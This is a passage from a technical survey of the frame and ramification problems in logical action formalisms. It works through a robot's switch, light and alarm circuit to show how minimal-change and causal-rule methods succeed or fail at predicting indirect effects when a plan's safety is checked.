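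Regressing a safety specification through the plan gives the condition that the starting situation must satisfy for the plan to be safe. A person can check that condition before the plan runs.

### The proof in one line

In the reduced model there is one action, toggling sw1, and its only effect is on sw1. The modeller has listed no effect on the alarm, so there is nothing to put into γ⁺ or γ⁻, and both are false. The general form becomes

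alarm(do(a, s)) ≡ false ∨ (alarm(s) ∧ ¬false)

which simplifies to

alarm(do(a, s)) ≡ alarm(s)

The safety proof now takes one line. By this axiom, the alarm is sounding after the toggle if and only if it was sounding at the start, and it wasn't. The argument relies on very little:

| Premise | Does the proof need it? | Is it true of the real circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm is off at the start | yes | yes |
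| The robot toggles sw1 and nothing else happens | yes | yes |
| Toggling sw1 changes the position of sw1 | no | yes |
| No action changes the alarm | yes | no |

The last premise is the completeness assumption applied to the alarm. Without it, the other three are compatible with the alarm going off, since the real circuit satisfies all of them. Once it is added, the proof no longer depends on what the robot does. The proof would still hold if the toggle's effect were reversed, or if the toggle were replaced with an action that sets fire to the building, as long as no effect on the alarm was listed.

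In the full circuit, closing either switch while the other is closed starts the alarm. If toggle₂ is the action of toggling sw2, the alarm's axiom should be

alarm(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = toggle ∧ ¬sw1(s) ∧ sw2(s)) ∨ (a = toggle₂ ∧ sw1(s) ∧ ¬sw2(s)) ∨ alarm(s)

Regressing "the alarm is sounding" through the robot's toggle now gives

(¬sw1(S₀) ∧ sw2(S₀)) ∨ alarm(S₀)

The reduced model gave only alarm(S₀). The safety proof implicitly relied on the part in brackets, which concerns a variable the proof did not contain. With sw1 open at the start, the plan is safe only if sw2 is open. Since sw2 is closed, the plan is unsafe.

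Nobody could have written this axiom in the reduced model, which has no word for sw2. But a weaker axiom of Schubert's kind was available:

¬alarm(s) ∧ alarm(do(a, s)) ⊃ a = toggle

The statement "if the alarm starts, somebody toggled sw1" is true of the real circuit as long as nobody touches sw2, and it leaves open whether a given toggle starts the alarm. If it replaces the successor state axiom, the safety proof fails, as it should. To write it, the modeller would not have needed to know about the second switch, only to suspect that the first might affect the alarm.

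### Valid, stated and true

The one-line proof is logically valid, and a computer can confirm this.

The proof also states its premise. Unlike a STRIPS description, it contains an axiom about the alarm that an electrician could read and reject. Reiter seems to have wanted the assumption of persistence to be explicit. In a 1997 debate in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change, he objected to a proposal that would have required researchers to build it into their basic picture of the world. Brachman and Levesque (2005) also acknowledge the premise in their lecture slides, *KR & R*, where they list among the limitations of the situation calculus that it allows "no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events". Reiter's form and its premise are still in use. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, apply the form to legal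 duties, such as the duty to lock a door again after unlocking it, and write that "named actions are the cause of every change in the world".

Still, writing the axiom down is a limited safeguard, because alarm(do(a, s)) ≡ alarm(s) looks the same whether the modeller traced every wire or never thought about the alarm. McCarthy and Hayes had to write their frame axioms by hand, so somebody had at least considered each pair of action and fluent. A program can generate a successor state axiom from the effect axioms, in which case perhaps nobody has considered it. Software that checks plans today still assumes, in its rule for computing the next state, that all effects are listed.

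The remaining claim, that the premise is true, depends on the wiring. Somebody has to inspect the circuit, or try the switch and listen. *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, by De Giacomo and Levesque, presents a form of regression for cases where sensor readings may be available but a solution to the frame problem may not. A robot with a microphone could use the reading in place of the axiom, but it would learn about the alarm only once it was sounding.

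Adding the missing fluents to the model does not fix the problem either if the modeller still lists only direct effects. Suppose the model contains both switches, the light and the constraint light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2, and the toggle's only listed effect is on sw1. The completeness assumption then yields light(do(a, s)) ≡ light(s). This contradicts the constraint when the robot closes sw1 with sw2 already closed, because the constraint implies that the light turns on, an effect that is not listed.

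## 1987 to 1994: deriving indirect effects from state constraints and minimal change

One way to resolve the contradiction between the constraint light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2 and the completeness assumption is to list the light as an effect of the toggle. In the late 1980s, several researchers instead tried to compute the missing effect from the constraint. They kept the list of direct effects and assumed that everything else changes only as much as the constraints require. For the circuit, this method gives two possible outcomes, and in one of them the second switch opens by itself.

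### Where the name comes from

The term "ramification" goes back to J. J. Finger's 1987 Stanford thesis, *Exploiting Constraints in Design Synthesis*. In *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith credit Finger with naming the ramification problem. According to Thielscher, however, the thesis was about a different problem and only inspired the name, which Ginsberg and Smith themselves proposed. Finger's ramifications are the logical consequences of a goal, and a planning program can use them to narrow its search. For example, if the goal is to have the light on, then sw2 must be closed, so the program can ignore any plan that leaves it open.

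### The possible worlds approach

Ginsberg and Smith describe a state by a set S of formulas. Some of these are protected, which means that no action may remove them, and state constraints usually belong to this group. An action has a set C of direct effects. Simply adding C to S can produce a contradiction, so the program deletes some unprotected formulas, but no more than it has to. Formally, a possible world is a subset T of S ∪ C such that

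- T contains all of C and every protected formula in S;
- T is consistent;
- no larger subset of S ∪ C meets the first two conditions.

Ginsberg and Smith introduced the method in *Reasoning about action. I* (1988) for domains too rich for anyone to anticipate every situation. In their example, a room has two ventilation ducts under the floor and becomes stuffy if both are blocked. A plant stands on one duct, and a robot puts the television on the other. There are then two possible worlds. In one the room becomes stuffy, and in the other the ventilation system displaces the plant and the air stays fresh. They accept both, since the answer might depend on how heavy the plant is. The program then keeps only the formulas that hold in both worlds, so it no longer records whether the plant is still on its duct or whether the room is stuffy.

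To find the possible worlds, the program looks for proofs that the direct effect is false and removes a formula from each. In the circuit without the alarm, S consists of the protected constraint and the three facts ¬sw1, sw2 and ¬light. The direct effect of the toggle is sw1, and there are two proofs against it. One is just the old fact ¬sw1. The other uses sw2 and ¬light, because if the second switch is closed and the light is off, the constraint implies that the first switch is open. The program must therefore delete ¬sw1 and one of the other two facts. Apart from the constraint, the possible worlds are

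{sw1, sw2} and {sw1, ¬light}

The first world implies that the light is on, and the second implies that sw2 is open. The two worlds share only sw1 and the constraint, so after a single toggle the program can't determine whether the light is on.

### The possible models approach

Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, objected that this method minimises changes to the description of the world rather than to the world itself. The results can therefore depend on whether a modeller writes a fact down or leaves it to be derived. In the circuit, ¬light already follows from ¬sw1 and the constraint, so a modeller might omit it. The method makes the right prediction because of that omission. The only proof against sw1 is then the old fact ¬sw1, so the light comes on in the only possible world.

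Another of Winslett's examples leads to a false conclusion. Aunt Agatha asks her robot to put the television on one of the two ducts, which adds "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2" to the description. She then asks for duct 1 in particular, but changes her mind and asks the robot to take the television off it. The "or" formula stays in the description because it never contradicts a new fact. Together with "not on duct 1", it implies that the television is on duct 2, although it could be on the floor. A safety proof that relied on the television's position would then have a false premise that no one had asserted.

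Winslett applied minimal change to states instead of formulas. Let M be the state before the action, E the direct effect, and Diff(M, M′) the set of fluents whose values differ between M and M′. Then M′ is a possible result if

1. E and all the state constraints are true in M′, and
2. no other state M″ that meets condition 1 has a Diff(M, M″) that is a proper subset of Diff(M, M′).

If the modeller doesn't know the starting state, the method computes the results for every possible starting state and collects them all. Under this definition, the results no longer depend on which true facts somebody wrote down. The definition makes no difference to the reduced model, which has no constraints.

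### Two results for one switch

The circuit without the alarm has three fluents and so eight combinations of values. Four satisfy the constraint, and sw1 is closed in two of those four:

| Fluent | Start | If the light comes on | If sw2 opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sw1 | open | closed | closed |
| sw2 | closed | closed | open |
| light | off | on | off |
| Changed fluents | | sw1, light | sw1, sw2 |

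One result changes the fluents sw1 and light, and the other changes sw1 and sw2. Neither set of changes contains the other, so both states are possible results. They are the only two states that satisfy the constraint and have sw1 closed, so minimal change rules out nothing in this case.

Comparing outcomes by the number of changed fluents gives a tie in this circuit, but a wrong answer when we add the alarm. The true outcome then changes three fluents (sw1, the light and the alarm), whereas only two change (sw1 and sw2) if sw2 opens by itself. A program that chose the outcome with fewer changes would predict a silent alarm and classify the plan as safe. Set inclusion keeps both outcomes, so a program that requires every possible outcome to be safe correctly rejects the plan. However, that program also can't prove harmless facts, such as that sw2 stays closed when the robot toggles sw1.

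The trouble is that the constraint implies both of these formulas:

sw1 ∧ sw2 ⊃ light

sw1 ∧ ¬light ⊃ ¬sw2

The two formulas are contrapositives with respect to sw2 and the light, so one is true exactly when the other is. The second is a good rule for diagnosis. If we see that the first switch is closed and the bulb is dark, we can conclude that the second switch is open. Finger uses constraints in a similar way, letting a planner infer from a lit bulb that the switches are closed without supposing that the bulb closes them. However, the second formula is misleading as a rule for predicting what an action will do.

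McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, prove that Winslett's definition is equivalent to an equation that makes the mistake easier to locate. If B is the set of constraints and L stands for any fluent or its negation, the possible results are the states M′ for which

M′ = {L : (M ∩ M′) ∪ E ∪ B ⊢ L}

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on the right follows from what is on the left. So a state is a possible result if and only if the facts that stayed the same, the direct effect and the constraints together imply all of its facts and no others. In the intended result, sw2 stayed closed and sw1 is now closed, so the light is on. In the other result, the light stayed off and sw1 is now closed, so sw2 is open. Both derivations are valid, but the second relies on the wrong assumption that the light stays off through inertia, when its value depends on the switches.

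### Dividing the fluents

An obvious repair is to stop applying inertia to the light. Vladimir Lifschitz did this in 1990 with a similar circuit, in which the light is on when two switches are in the same position. He treated the switches as "frame" fluents, which are subject to inertia, and the light as a "non-frame" fluent, whose value follows from theirs. Fikes and Nilsson's distinction between primitive and derived facts in STRIPS had much the same purpose. Kartha and Lifschitz developed the approach further in *Actions with Indirect Effects* (1994). According to *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, their version adds a third class, for frame fluents that are released from inertia.

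The two-way division gives the right result for the light but not for the alarm. If the alarm is a frame fluent, the true outcome changes the frame fluents sw1 and alarm, while the wrong one changes sw1 and sw2. Neither set contains the other, so both changes are minimal and the model again permits two results. If the alarm is a non-frame fluent, it has no inertia, and the switches don't determine its value when the light is off. The model then allows the alarm to start while the robot waits, so even a plan to do nothing can't be proved safe.

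Ranking the fluents works better. In a typical version described by Thielscher, the program compares changes to "primary" fluents first and considers "secondary" fluents only if the primary changes are the same. If the switches are primary and the light and the alarm are secondary, the true outcome changes one primary fluent, sw1, and the wrong outcome changes two. The program therefore predicts the light and the alarm. Secondary fluents still have some inertia, so the alarm doesn't start without a reason.

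Winslett had already proposed priorities of this kind. In one of her examples, both ducts are blocked and the robot takes the television off one of them. Plain minimal change gives six possible results, and in some of them a newspaper or magazine moves onto the free duct by itself and the room stays stuffy. If changes of location count as more serious than changes in blockage or stuffiness, only one result remains, in which the other objects stay where they are and the room airs out.

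### A switch that fits neither class

The ranking requires each fluent to have one place in the order. Thielscher's counterexample adds a third switch and a relay, an electrically operated device that forces sw2 open when it is active. The first switch now has an up position, which connects it to the bulb, and a down position, which connects it to the relay. If sw1 is true when that switch is up, the constraints are

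light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2

relay ≡ ¬sw1 ∧ sw3

relay ⊃ ¬sw2

At the start, the first switch is down, sw2 is closed, sw3 is open, and the relay and the light are off. Someone closes sw3. In the real circuit this activates the relay, which opens sw2.

For the same reasons as before, sw1 and sw2 should be primary, and the light and the relay secondary. But the constraints also permit a state in which sw1 flips up by itself, the relay stays off and the light comes on. Apart from sw3, which changes in both cases, each outcome changes one primary fluent, sw2 in the true outcome and sw1 in the other, so the ranking can't decide between them. The difficulty is that sw2 controls the light but is controlled by the relay, so it would have to be primary for one constraint and secondary for another.

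A third rank would solve this case. With sw1 at the top, sw2 and the relay in the middle, and the light at the bottom, only the true outcome remains. But two similar switches then belong to different classes, and the modeller has to trace the effects through the circuit to classify them. That is a good part of the work the constraints were supposed to save, and a larger domain may need more ranks. In *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing*, Thielscher argues that no syntactic criterion can determine whether the light or the switch should change, and adds information about which fluents can directly affect which others. This is the idea behind the causal rules that several researchers proposed from 1995 onwards.

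### When minimal change misses the alarm

So far, minimal change has produced too many results. A cautious program can still use them as long as they include the true outcome. In another of Thielscher's circuits, the true outcome may be missing. Closing sw1 completes both the bulb's circuit and the relay's circuit, because sw2 and sw3 are already closed. The relay then opens sw2, so the light ends up off. Before sw2 opens, however, the bulb may light up for an instant. A light detector, which stays on once triggered, may or may not register the flash.

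Suppose that the detector is the alarm. There are then two outcomes that a careful engineer would expect:

| | Alarm stays silent | Alarm registers the flash |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fluents | sw1, sw2, relay | sw1, sw2, relay, alarm |
| Satisfies all the constraints | yes | yes |
| Possible result under minimal change | yes | no |

The changes in the silent outcome are a proper subset of the changes in the outcome where the alarm sounds, so minimal change discards the second outcome. Ranking the fluents doesn't help, because the silent outcome has no extra change in any rank. A program could therefore prove that the alarm stays silent, even though the model includes every relevant component and all its constraints are true. This safety proof fails because of the assumption that nothing changes unless the constraints force it to, whereas the proof in the reduced model failed because the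 second switch and the bulb were missing. The assumption is wrong because a short-lived event can leave a lasting effect that the final state doesn't explain.

Thielscher concludes that a method for indirect effects should exclude changes that have no cause, which are not always the same as changes beyond the minimum. I see no way to make minimal change work here except by describing the flash as a separate state.

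### Constraints that forbid an action

Some constraints should rule out an action rather than give it an indirect effect. McCain and Turner apply Winslett's definition to the dead turkey from the first section. The nearest state in which the turkey walks is one in which it is alive again, so under this definition the action revives the turkey.

Ginsberg and Smith had seen that a constraint alone doesn't determine whether an action will fail or have an indirect effect. If a robot tries to move a block to a place where another block is standing, the constraint that two blocks can't be in the same place might stop the movement, but a sufficiently powerful arm might knock the other block aside. A potato in the tailpipe may keep a car from starting, but one in an exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle almost certainly wouldn't prevent a launch.

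Lin and Reiter (1994), in *State Constraints Revisited*, distinguished between ramification constraints, which yield indirect effects, and qualification constraints, which yield preconditions. McCain and Turner retell one of their examples in a simplified form. In an ancient kingdom there are two blocks, and by order of the emperor at most one of them may be yellow. With Y₁ for "the first block is yellow" and Y₂ for the second, the constraint is

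¬(Y₁ ∧ Y₂)

If the second block is already yellow, nobody can paint the first one yellow. But if we treat the decree as a ramification constraint, painting the first block makes the second one lose its colour. Compare this with a pair of switches that Thielscher connects by a spring so that they can't both be closed:

¬(sw1 ∧ sw2)

Here closing one switch does push the other open. The two formulas are the same except for the names of the fluents, so a program that uses only the formula must get one of the examples wrong. Baral's *Reasoning About Actions* proposed a language that lets a modeller specify such constraints differently even though they look the same in first-order logic.

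Ginsberg and Smith's own solution, published in *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem* (1987), was to give each action a list of the constraints that can block it. The program first computes the result as if those constraints did not exist, then checks whether the result violates any of them. Suppose block A is rigidly connected to block B, and the robot moves A to where B is standing. B moves along with A, so nothing is in the way and the action succeeds. If a third block, C, is standing where B has to go, the computed result puts B and C in the same place. This violates the constraint that two blocks can't occupy the same place, so the action fails. The modeller only has to specify that collisions can block a move, and doesn't need to foresee either arrangement.

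Ginsberg and Smith define the result of a blocked action as the old state, unchanged. They acknowledge that this does not predict what would happen if somebody tried the action anyway. For example, one block might bump into another and stop, or push it away, or one of them might be damaged. Predicting the outcome would require a more detailed model, such as one with forces and accelerations.

A modeller who puts a constraint on the wrong list can therefore make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose the full circuit has light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2 on the list of constraints that can block toggling sw1. The program first ignores that constraint and computes a state in which both switches are closed and the bulb is dark. This state violates the constraint, so the program treats closing sw1 as impossible and leaves the starting state unchanged, with the alarm silent. If the program also checks the goal,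 it will report that the plan fails, because sw1 never closes in the model. If it checks only the safety specification, it will approve the plan, and a robot that carries it out will close the switch and set off the alarm.

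## 1995 to 2013: causal rules for indirect effects

Minimal change allowed sw2 to open by itself because the constraint light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2 doesn't record that switches control bulbs, not the reverse. From 1995 onwards, several researchers added this direction using causal rules, which state that one condition or change brings about another. A program can use such a rule to predict the light from the switches, but not a switch from the light. With the right rules, the methods below all predict that the alarm sounds in the full circuit. They disagree about harder examples, and all require someone to know which fluents influence which.

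### Lin's Caused predicate

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that constraints on which fluents are true are too weak to determine what an action does. One of his examples is a suitcase with two latches that springs open when both are up. Suppose that latch 2 is up, latch 1 is down and the suitcase is closed, and somebody flips latch 1 up. The constraint

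up₁(s) ∧ up₂(s) ⊃ open(s)

is true afterwards if the suitcase opens, but also if latch 2 drops. So the suitcase has two possible outcomes under minimal change, just like the circuit.

Lin added a predicate to the situation calculus. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, which the formula leaves unspecified, causes fluent p to have truth value v in situation s. The rule for the suitcase becomes

up₁(s) ∧ up₂(s) ⊃ Caused(open, true, s)

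Further axioms ensure that if something causes a fluent to have a value, the fluent has that value, so this rule implies the old constraint. The rule also implies that the latches cause the suitcase to open, which the constraint left out.

Lin then circumscribes Caused, so that a fluent has a cause only where the rules and the direct effects provide one. Inertia applies only to fluents without a cause. As Thielscher writes the axiom,

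¬∃v Caused(f, v, do(a, s)) ⊃ (holds(f, do(a, s)) ≡ holds(f, s))

Flipping latch 1 causes it to be up. No rule gives latch 2 a cause for being up or down, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to be open. Minimal change also allowed latch 2 to drop, because the suitcase then stayed closed. The causal rules exclude that outcome because latch 2 would need its own cause to drop.

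In an online discussion in 1998, Peter Grünwald objected that it isn't clear what has to happen in the real world for something to "cause" a fluent to have a value. He used the suitcase as his example. If both latches have been up since yesterday and nobody has touched them, Lin's rule still makes Caused(open, true, s) true, so the predicate covers keeping a suitcase open as well as opening it. This doesn't harm the predictions, but it gives a modeller little basis for deciding whether a proposed rule is correct.

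Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, implemented the method as a program. His motivating example is a large C program, where changing one pointer can change many others. Listing all those effects is hard, but they follow from a single principle that when a pointer's value changes, so do the values of all pointers to the same memory location. The modeller writes the direct effects and the causal rules, and Lin's program works out a successor state axiom for each action and fluent.

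For the full circuit, suitable rules are that two closed switches cause the light to be on, that either switch being open causes it to be off, and that the light being on causes the alarm to sound. If init(f) is the value of f before the robot toggles sw1 and succ(f) is its value afterwards, the procedure gives, after some simplification,

succ(sw1) ≡ ¬init(sw1)

succ(sw2) ≡ init(sw2)

succ(light) ≡ succ(sw1) ∧ succ(sw2)

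succ(alarm) ≡ succ(light) ∨ init(alarm)

Eliminating succ from the right-hand side of the last line yields

succ(alarm) ≡ (¬init(sw1) ∧ init(sw2)) ∨ init(alarm)

We got this condition earlier by regression from the alarm's successor state axiom, but the modeller had to trace the wiring and write that axiom by hand. Here the condition follows from rules that don't mention toggling. The same rules also give the axiom for toggling sw2, and the program can convert the results into operators for a planner, so nobody has to copy each dependency into every operator. The program must write out every rule for every object, so it can only handle finite lists of objects.

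### McCain and Turner's fixpoint

McCain and Turner wrote causal rules as inference rules. A rule φ ⇒ ψ permits the step from φ to ψ, but not the step from ¬ψ to ¬φ. They then took the equation that is equivalent to Winslett's minimal change and replaced its constraints with a set C of such rules. If M is the state before the action and E the direct effect, a state M′ is a possible next state if

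M′ = {L : (M ∩ M′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

The symbol ⊢_C means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left by ordinary logic together with the rules in C. To apply the definition, we guess a next state, take the facts in it that haven't changed, add the direct effect, and derive everything we can. The guess is correct if we get back exactly the state we guessed, which is then called a fixpoint.

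For the full circuit the rules are

sw1 ∧ sw2 ⇒ light

¬sw1 ⇒ ¬light

¬sw2 ⇒ ¬light

light ⇒ alarm

At the start sw1 is open, sw2 is closed, and the light and the alarm are off. The direct effect is that sw1 is closed. Three candidates for the rest of the next state are worth checking:

| Candidate | Unchanged facts | What the rules add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sw2 closed, light on, alarm sounding | sw2 closed | light on, alarm sounding | accepted |
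| sw2 open, light off, alarm silent | light off, alarm silent | nothing | rejected, because "sw2 open" doesn't follow |
| sw2 closed, light off, alarm silent | all three | light on, alarm sounding | rejected, because of a contradiction |

In the candidate where sw2 opens by itself, the unchanged facts and the direct effect are "light off", "alarm silent" and "sw1 closed". With the old constraint, we could infer from these that sw2 is open. The rule sw1 ∧ sw2 ⇒ light doesn't allow that inference, and no other rule has "sw2 open" as its conclusion, so nothing causes the change. Of the eight combinations in which sw1 is closed, only the one with the alarm sounding passes the test.

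McCain and Turner describe the difference as replacing "implied" with "caused" in the definition of a ramification. This also yields preconditions, since nobody can perform an action that implies a change it doesn't cause. With the rule ¬alive ⇒ ¬walking, for example, enticing a dead turkey to walk has no next state, because the turkey would have to come back to life and no rule has that as its conclusion.

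The modeller can also distinguish the emperor's decree about yellow blocks from the spring between two switches, though both constraints have the same form. The modeller writes the spring as True ⇒ ¬(sw1 ∧ sw2), which can cause a switch to open, and the decree as (Y₁ ∧ Y₂) ⇒ False, which can only rule out a result. McCain and Turner prove that writing every constraint as True ⇒ φ gives Winslett's method again. Writing light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2 this way would again produce a result in which sw2 opens by itself, so the improvement comes entirely from the direction of the rules.

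In 1993 Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg had also represented causal laws as inference rules, but used them to define which changes are minimal. McCain and Turner compare the two methods with an action that puts water or wine on the table in a house that has no wine. In their own method, the action puts water on the table. Brewka and Hertzberg's method also allows a result in which the house has acquired wine.

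### Thielscher's causal relationships

The fixpoint test compares the state before an action with a finished state after it. Thielscher's method instead builds up the new state one indirect effect at a time. His rules, called causal relationships, have the form

ε causes ρ if Φ

Here ε and ρ are each a fluent or its negation, and Φ is a condition on the state. The program keeps a pair (S, E), where S is the state computed so far and E is the set of effects so far. It can use a relationship if Φ is true in S, ρ is false in S, and ε is in E. It then makes ρ true in S and adds it to E, removing the negation of ρ from both. A state is a possible result of the action if some series of these steps leads to it and it satisfies all the constraints.

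Closing sw1 in the full circuit takes two steps after the direct effect:

| Relationship used | sw1 | sw2 | light | alarm | Effects so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (direct effect) | closed | closed | off | silent | sw1 |
| sw1 causes light if sw2 | closed | closed | on | silent | sw1, light |
| light causes alarm | closed | closed | on | sounding | sw1, light, alarm |

The first two rows each violate a constraint, and the last row satisfies them all. No relationship leads to a state in which sw2 is open.

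Thielscher's pair of spring-linked switches shows why the program has to record the effects as well as the state. The spring gives rise to two relationships, "sw1 causes ¬sw2" and "sw2 causes ¬sw1". Whichever switch somebody closes, the direct effect produces the same state, in which both are closed:

| Closed at the start | Action | State after the direct effect | Effects so far | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
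| sw2 | close sw1 | both closed | sw1 | only sw1 closed |
| sw1 | close sw2 | both closed | sw2 | only sw2 closed |

A program that kept only the state could use either relationship, and might reopen the switch that somebody has just closed.

The record of effects also helps with a trapdoor for hunting turkeys. Opening the trapdoor under a turkey kills it, but the turkey is too alert to walk onto a trapdoor that is already open. Thielscher therefore includes "trap-open causes ¬alive if at-trap" but omits "at-trap causes ¬alive if trap-open", which makes it impossible to entice the turkey onto an open trap. The omission assumes an alert turkey and would be wrong for a careless one. The inference rule at-trap ∧ trap-open ⇒ ¬alive can't express this difference, because it applies no matter which condition came first. Lin's formulas can, because Caused may also appear among the conditions of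 a rule.

### Influence information

Thielscher generates the relationships from the state constraints and influence information, which is a list of pairs of fluents. A pair (f, g) means that a change in f might directly affect g. For the full circuit, the modeller lists (sw1, light), (sw2, light) and (light, alarm).

The program first rewrites the constraints as four "or" formulas:

¬sw1 ∨ ¬sw2 ∨ light

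sw1 ∨ ¬light

sw2 ∨ ¬light

¬light ∨ alarm

When an effect makes one of these formulas false, changing any other fluent in it would make it true again. For example, closing sw1 while sw2 is closed and the light is off makes the first formula false, and either turning on the light or opening sw2 would repair it. Each such repair is a possible causal relationship, and the four formulas give twelve. The program keeps "sw1 causes light if sw2" because (sw1, light) is on the list, and discards "sw1 causes ¬sw2 if ¬light" because (sw1, sw2) is not. The five relationships that remain match how the circuit works.

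The list contains only direct influences, so the modeller doesn't have to trace chains of effects. It also handles the relay circuit that the two-way ranking of fluents could not, because the modeller can list both (relay, sw2) and (sw2, light). For the main switch with n sub-circuits, Thielscher needs 4n relationships instead of 2ⁿ⁺¹ action laws, or 40 instead of 2,048 when n is 10. The modeller can add another constraint without changing the existing relationships.

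The influences a modeller lists can differ from physical causation. Suppose a bulb lights when either of two switches is closed, and the modeller includes an action described only as "turn on the light". For the program to conclude that somebody must have closed one of the switches, she has to list the light as influencing the switches. The list therefore records the directions in which she wants to derive changes, and the constraints can't be used to check whether she chose correctly.

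### The flash that sets off the alarm

In the circuit with the relay and the light detector, minimal change missed the outcome in which a brief flash of the bulb sets off the alarm. When somebody closes sw1, Thielscher's method finds this outcome with the following steps:

1. sw1 causes light if sw2.
2. light causes alarm.
3. sw1 causes relay if sw3.
4. relay causes ¬sw2.
5. ¬sw2 causes ¬light.

In the final state, sw2 is open, the light is off and the alarm is sounding. The program can also use only steps 3 and 4, which leads to a state that is the same except that the alarm is silent. It returns both outcomes, so a checker that requires every outcome to be safe will reject the plan.

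McCain and Turner's test accepts only the outcome in which the alarm stays silent. In the state where the alarm sounds, the unchanged facts are "sw3 closed" and "light off". From these and "sw1 closed", the rules derive that the relay is active and sw2 is open, but not that the alarm sounds, because the only rule for the alarm requires the light to be on. Thielscher points out that Lin's method is also based on minimal change, and that methods which justify effects from only the initial and final states can't use what happens in between. He proves that his own method finds every next state that McCain and Turner's does, as long as no rule has an "or" in its conclusion. So causal rules prevent switches from moving without a cause, but a checker that uses them can still certify this plan as safe when the alarm might go off.

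### Constraints that fail for a moment

Building up a state step by step can also predict effects that wouldn't really happen. *Steady Versus Stabilizing State Constraints* (Thielscher 1998) gives the example of a full bowl of soup on a table. Lifting only one side of the table spills the soup and stains the cloth, but lifting both sides together keeps the bowl level. The model's constraints are that each side is either on the ground or in the air, and that there is a stain if exactly one side is in the air.

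The direct effect of lifting both sides is that neither is on the ground. The program then has to derive that each side is in the air, one side at a time. After it updates the left side, the model describes a tilted table, although the real table never tilts. The relationship "left side in the air causes stain if the right side is not" can now apply, and the stain remains after the program updates the right side.

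Thielscher's remedy is to divide the constraints into steady and stabilizing ones. A steady constraint, such as the one about the ground and the air, can't fail even for an instant. A stabilizing constraint can fail briefly after an action, as when all the ventilation ducts in a room have just been blocked but the air is still fresh. The program uses relationships from steady constraints until all of those constraints are true, then uses one from a stabilizing constraint, and repeats. This puts the right side of the table in the air before the program checks for a stain, so the cloth stays clean. All the constraints in the circuit are stabilizing, so the flash can still trigger the alarm.

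One could instead specify how long each effect takes. Thielscher objects that people often don't know these delays, and that the modeller would also have to rule out other actions during them. An advantage of his treatment for checking plans is that it gives both outcomes when the modeller doesn't know whether the relay is faster than the alarm. A modeller who had to choose one delay could choose wrongly and miss the dangerous outcome.

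Van Belleghem, Denecker and Theseider Dupré (2002), in *A Constructive Approach to the Ramification Problem*, prefer to state delays explicitly where they exist and to treat other effects as simultaneous. Their rule for a glass of water on a similar table has a whole formula as its trigger:

initiating ¬(up_l ↔ up_r) causes spill if on_table

The water spills when the two sides reach different heights. If both sides rise together, this condition never becomes true, so the rule doesn't apply and the modeller doesn't need to sort the constraints.

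### Rules that justify each other

Van Belleghem and colleagues also discuss two connected gear wheels. If either wheel starts turning, so does the other. Suppose we define what causes each wheel to turn by listing all the possibilities:

caused(turn₁) ≡ start₁ ∨ caused(turn₂)

caused(turn₂) ≡ start₂ ∨ caused(turn₁)

If nobody starts either wheel, these formulas are true when neither wheel has a cause for turning, but also when both do, since each wheel's turning then counts as the cause of the other's. Charles Elkan had proposed complete lists of causes like these in 1992, and Thielscher noted that they fail to rule out unmotivated changes when fluents depend on each other. Lin's compiler has a similar difficulty with the rule that p causes p. If p is false at the start, the resulting axiom does not determine whether p is true after an unrelated action.

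Van Belleghem and colleagues solve this by treating the rules as an inductive definition, like defining a person's descendants as their children and their children's descendants. A fluent has a cause only if a finite chain of rules leads back to an action or to facts about the starting state. When someone starts the first wheel, the second wheel's motion can be traced through the first wheel's motion to that action. If nobody starts either wheel, each wheel's motion could be justified only by the other's, so neither motion has a cause. McCain and Turner's test also excludes this motion, because its derivations must start from unchanged facts and direct effects.

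Minimising the set of causes would work for the gear wheels but not for the table, where the left side's rise spills the water only if the right side has no cause to rise. Minimisation then runs into the same kind of trouble as in the Yale shooting problem. The inductive definition works in layers, determining first which sides rise and then whether the water spills. Some sets of rules have no such order, as when a fluent has a cause only if it has none, and the definition can then leave the result undefined. Other rules lead to a contradiction. For example, if a fluent's becoming true causes it to become false, an action that makes it true gives it a cause for each value. Van Belleghem and colleagues treat both cases as errors and disallow the action.

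Hannes Strass and Michael Thielscher published a solution in ordinary first-order logic in 2013, which excludes circular justifications with loop formulas. A loop formula states that a group of mutually dependent effects must have a cause outside the group. For the gear wheels it is

caused(turn₁) ∨ caused(turn₂) ⊃ start₁ ∨ start₂

With this formula added to the two definitions, the wheels can't start each other.

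### Effects that no constraint requires

Van Belleghem and colleagues think their predecessors tied causal rules too closely to state constraints. Their example is a counter that goes up by one whenever the voltage on a wire changes from 0 to 1. The voltage at a given moment doesn't determine the number on the counter, so no state constraint connects them.

In Thielscher's method, a relationship is optional unless a constraint forces the program to use it. Van Belleghem and colleagues prove that his "a causes b" is equivalent to their "a possibly causes b". After the voltage rises, the state already satisfies every constraint, so the program may leave the counter unchanged. It may also apply the relationship repeatedly and reach any higher number, because the change in voltage remains among the effects so far. After even one pulse, it would then be impossible to prove that the counter stays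 below five. This error is at least on the cautious side, as long as the program computes every possible result. If it stopped at the first state that satisfied all the constraints, it would report that the counter hadn't moved.

### The event calculus, PMON and C+

Similar ideas appeared in other formalisms. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, describes a history of events instead of a tree of possible situations. A fluent is true at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and no later event has terminated it. PMON, a logic with explicit time points, has a predicate called Occlude that exempts a fluent from inertia at a particular time. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* calls Lin's predicate and his way of minimising it "virtually analogous" to PMON's approach.

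C+, developed in the early 2000s, is a language for describing actions. *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* credits Lin with C+'s distinction between being true and being caused. C+ also allows fluents with more than two values, such as the position of a dial.

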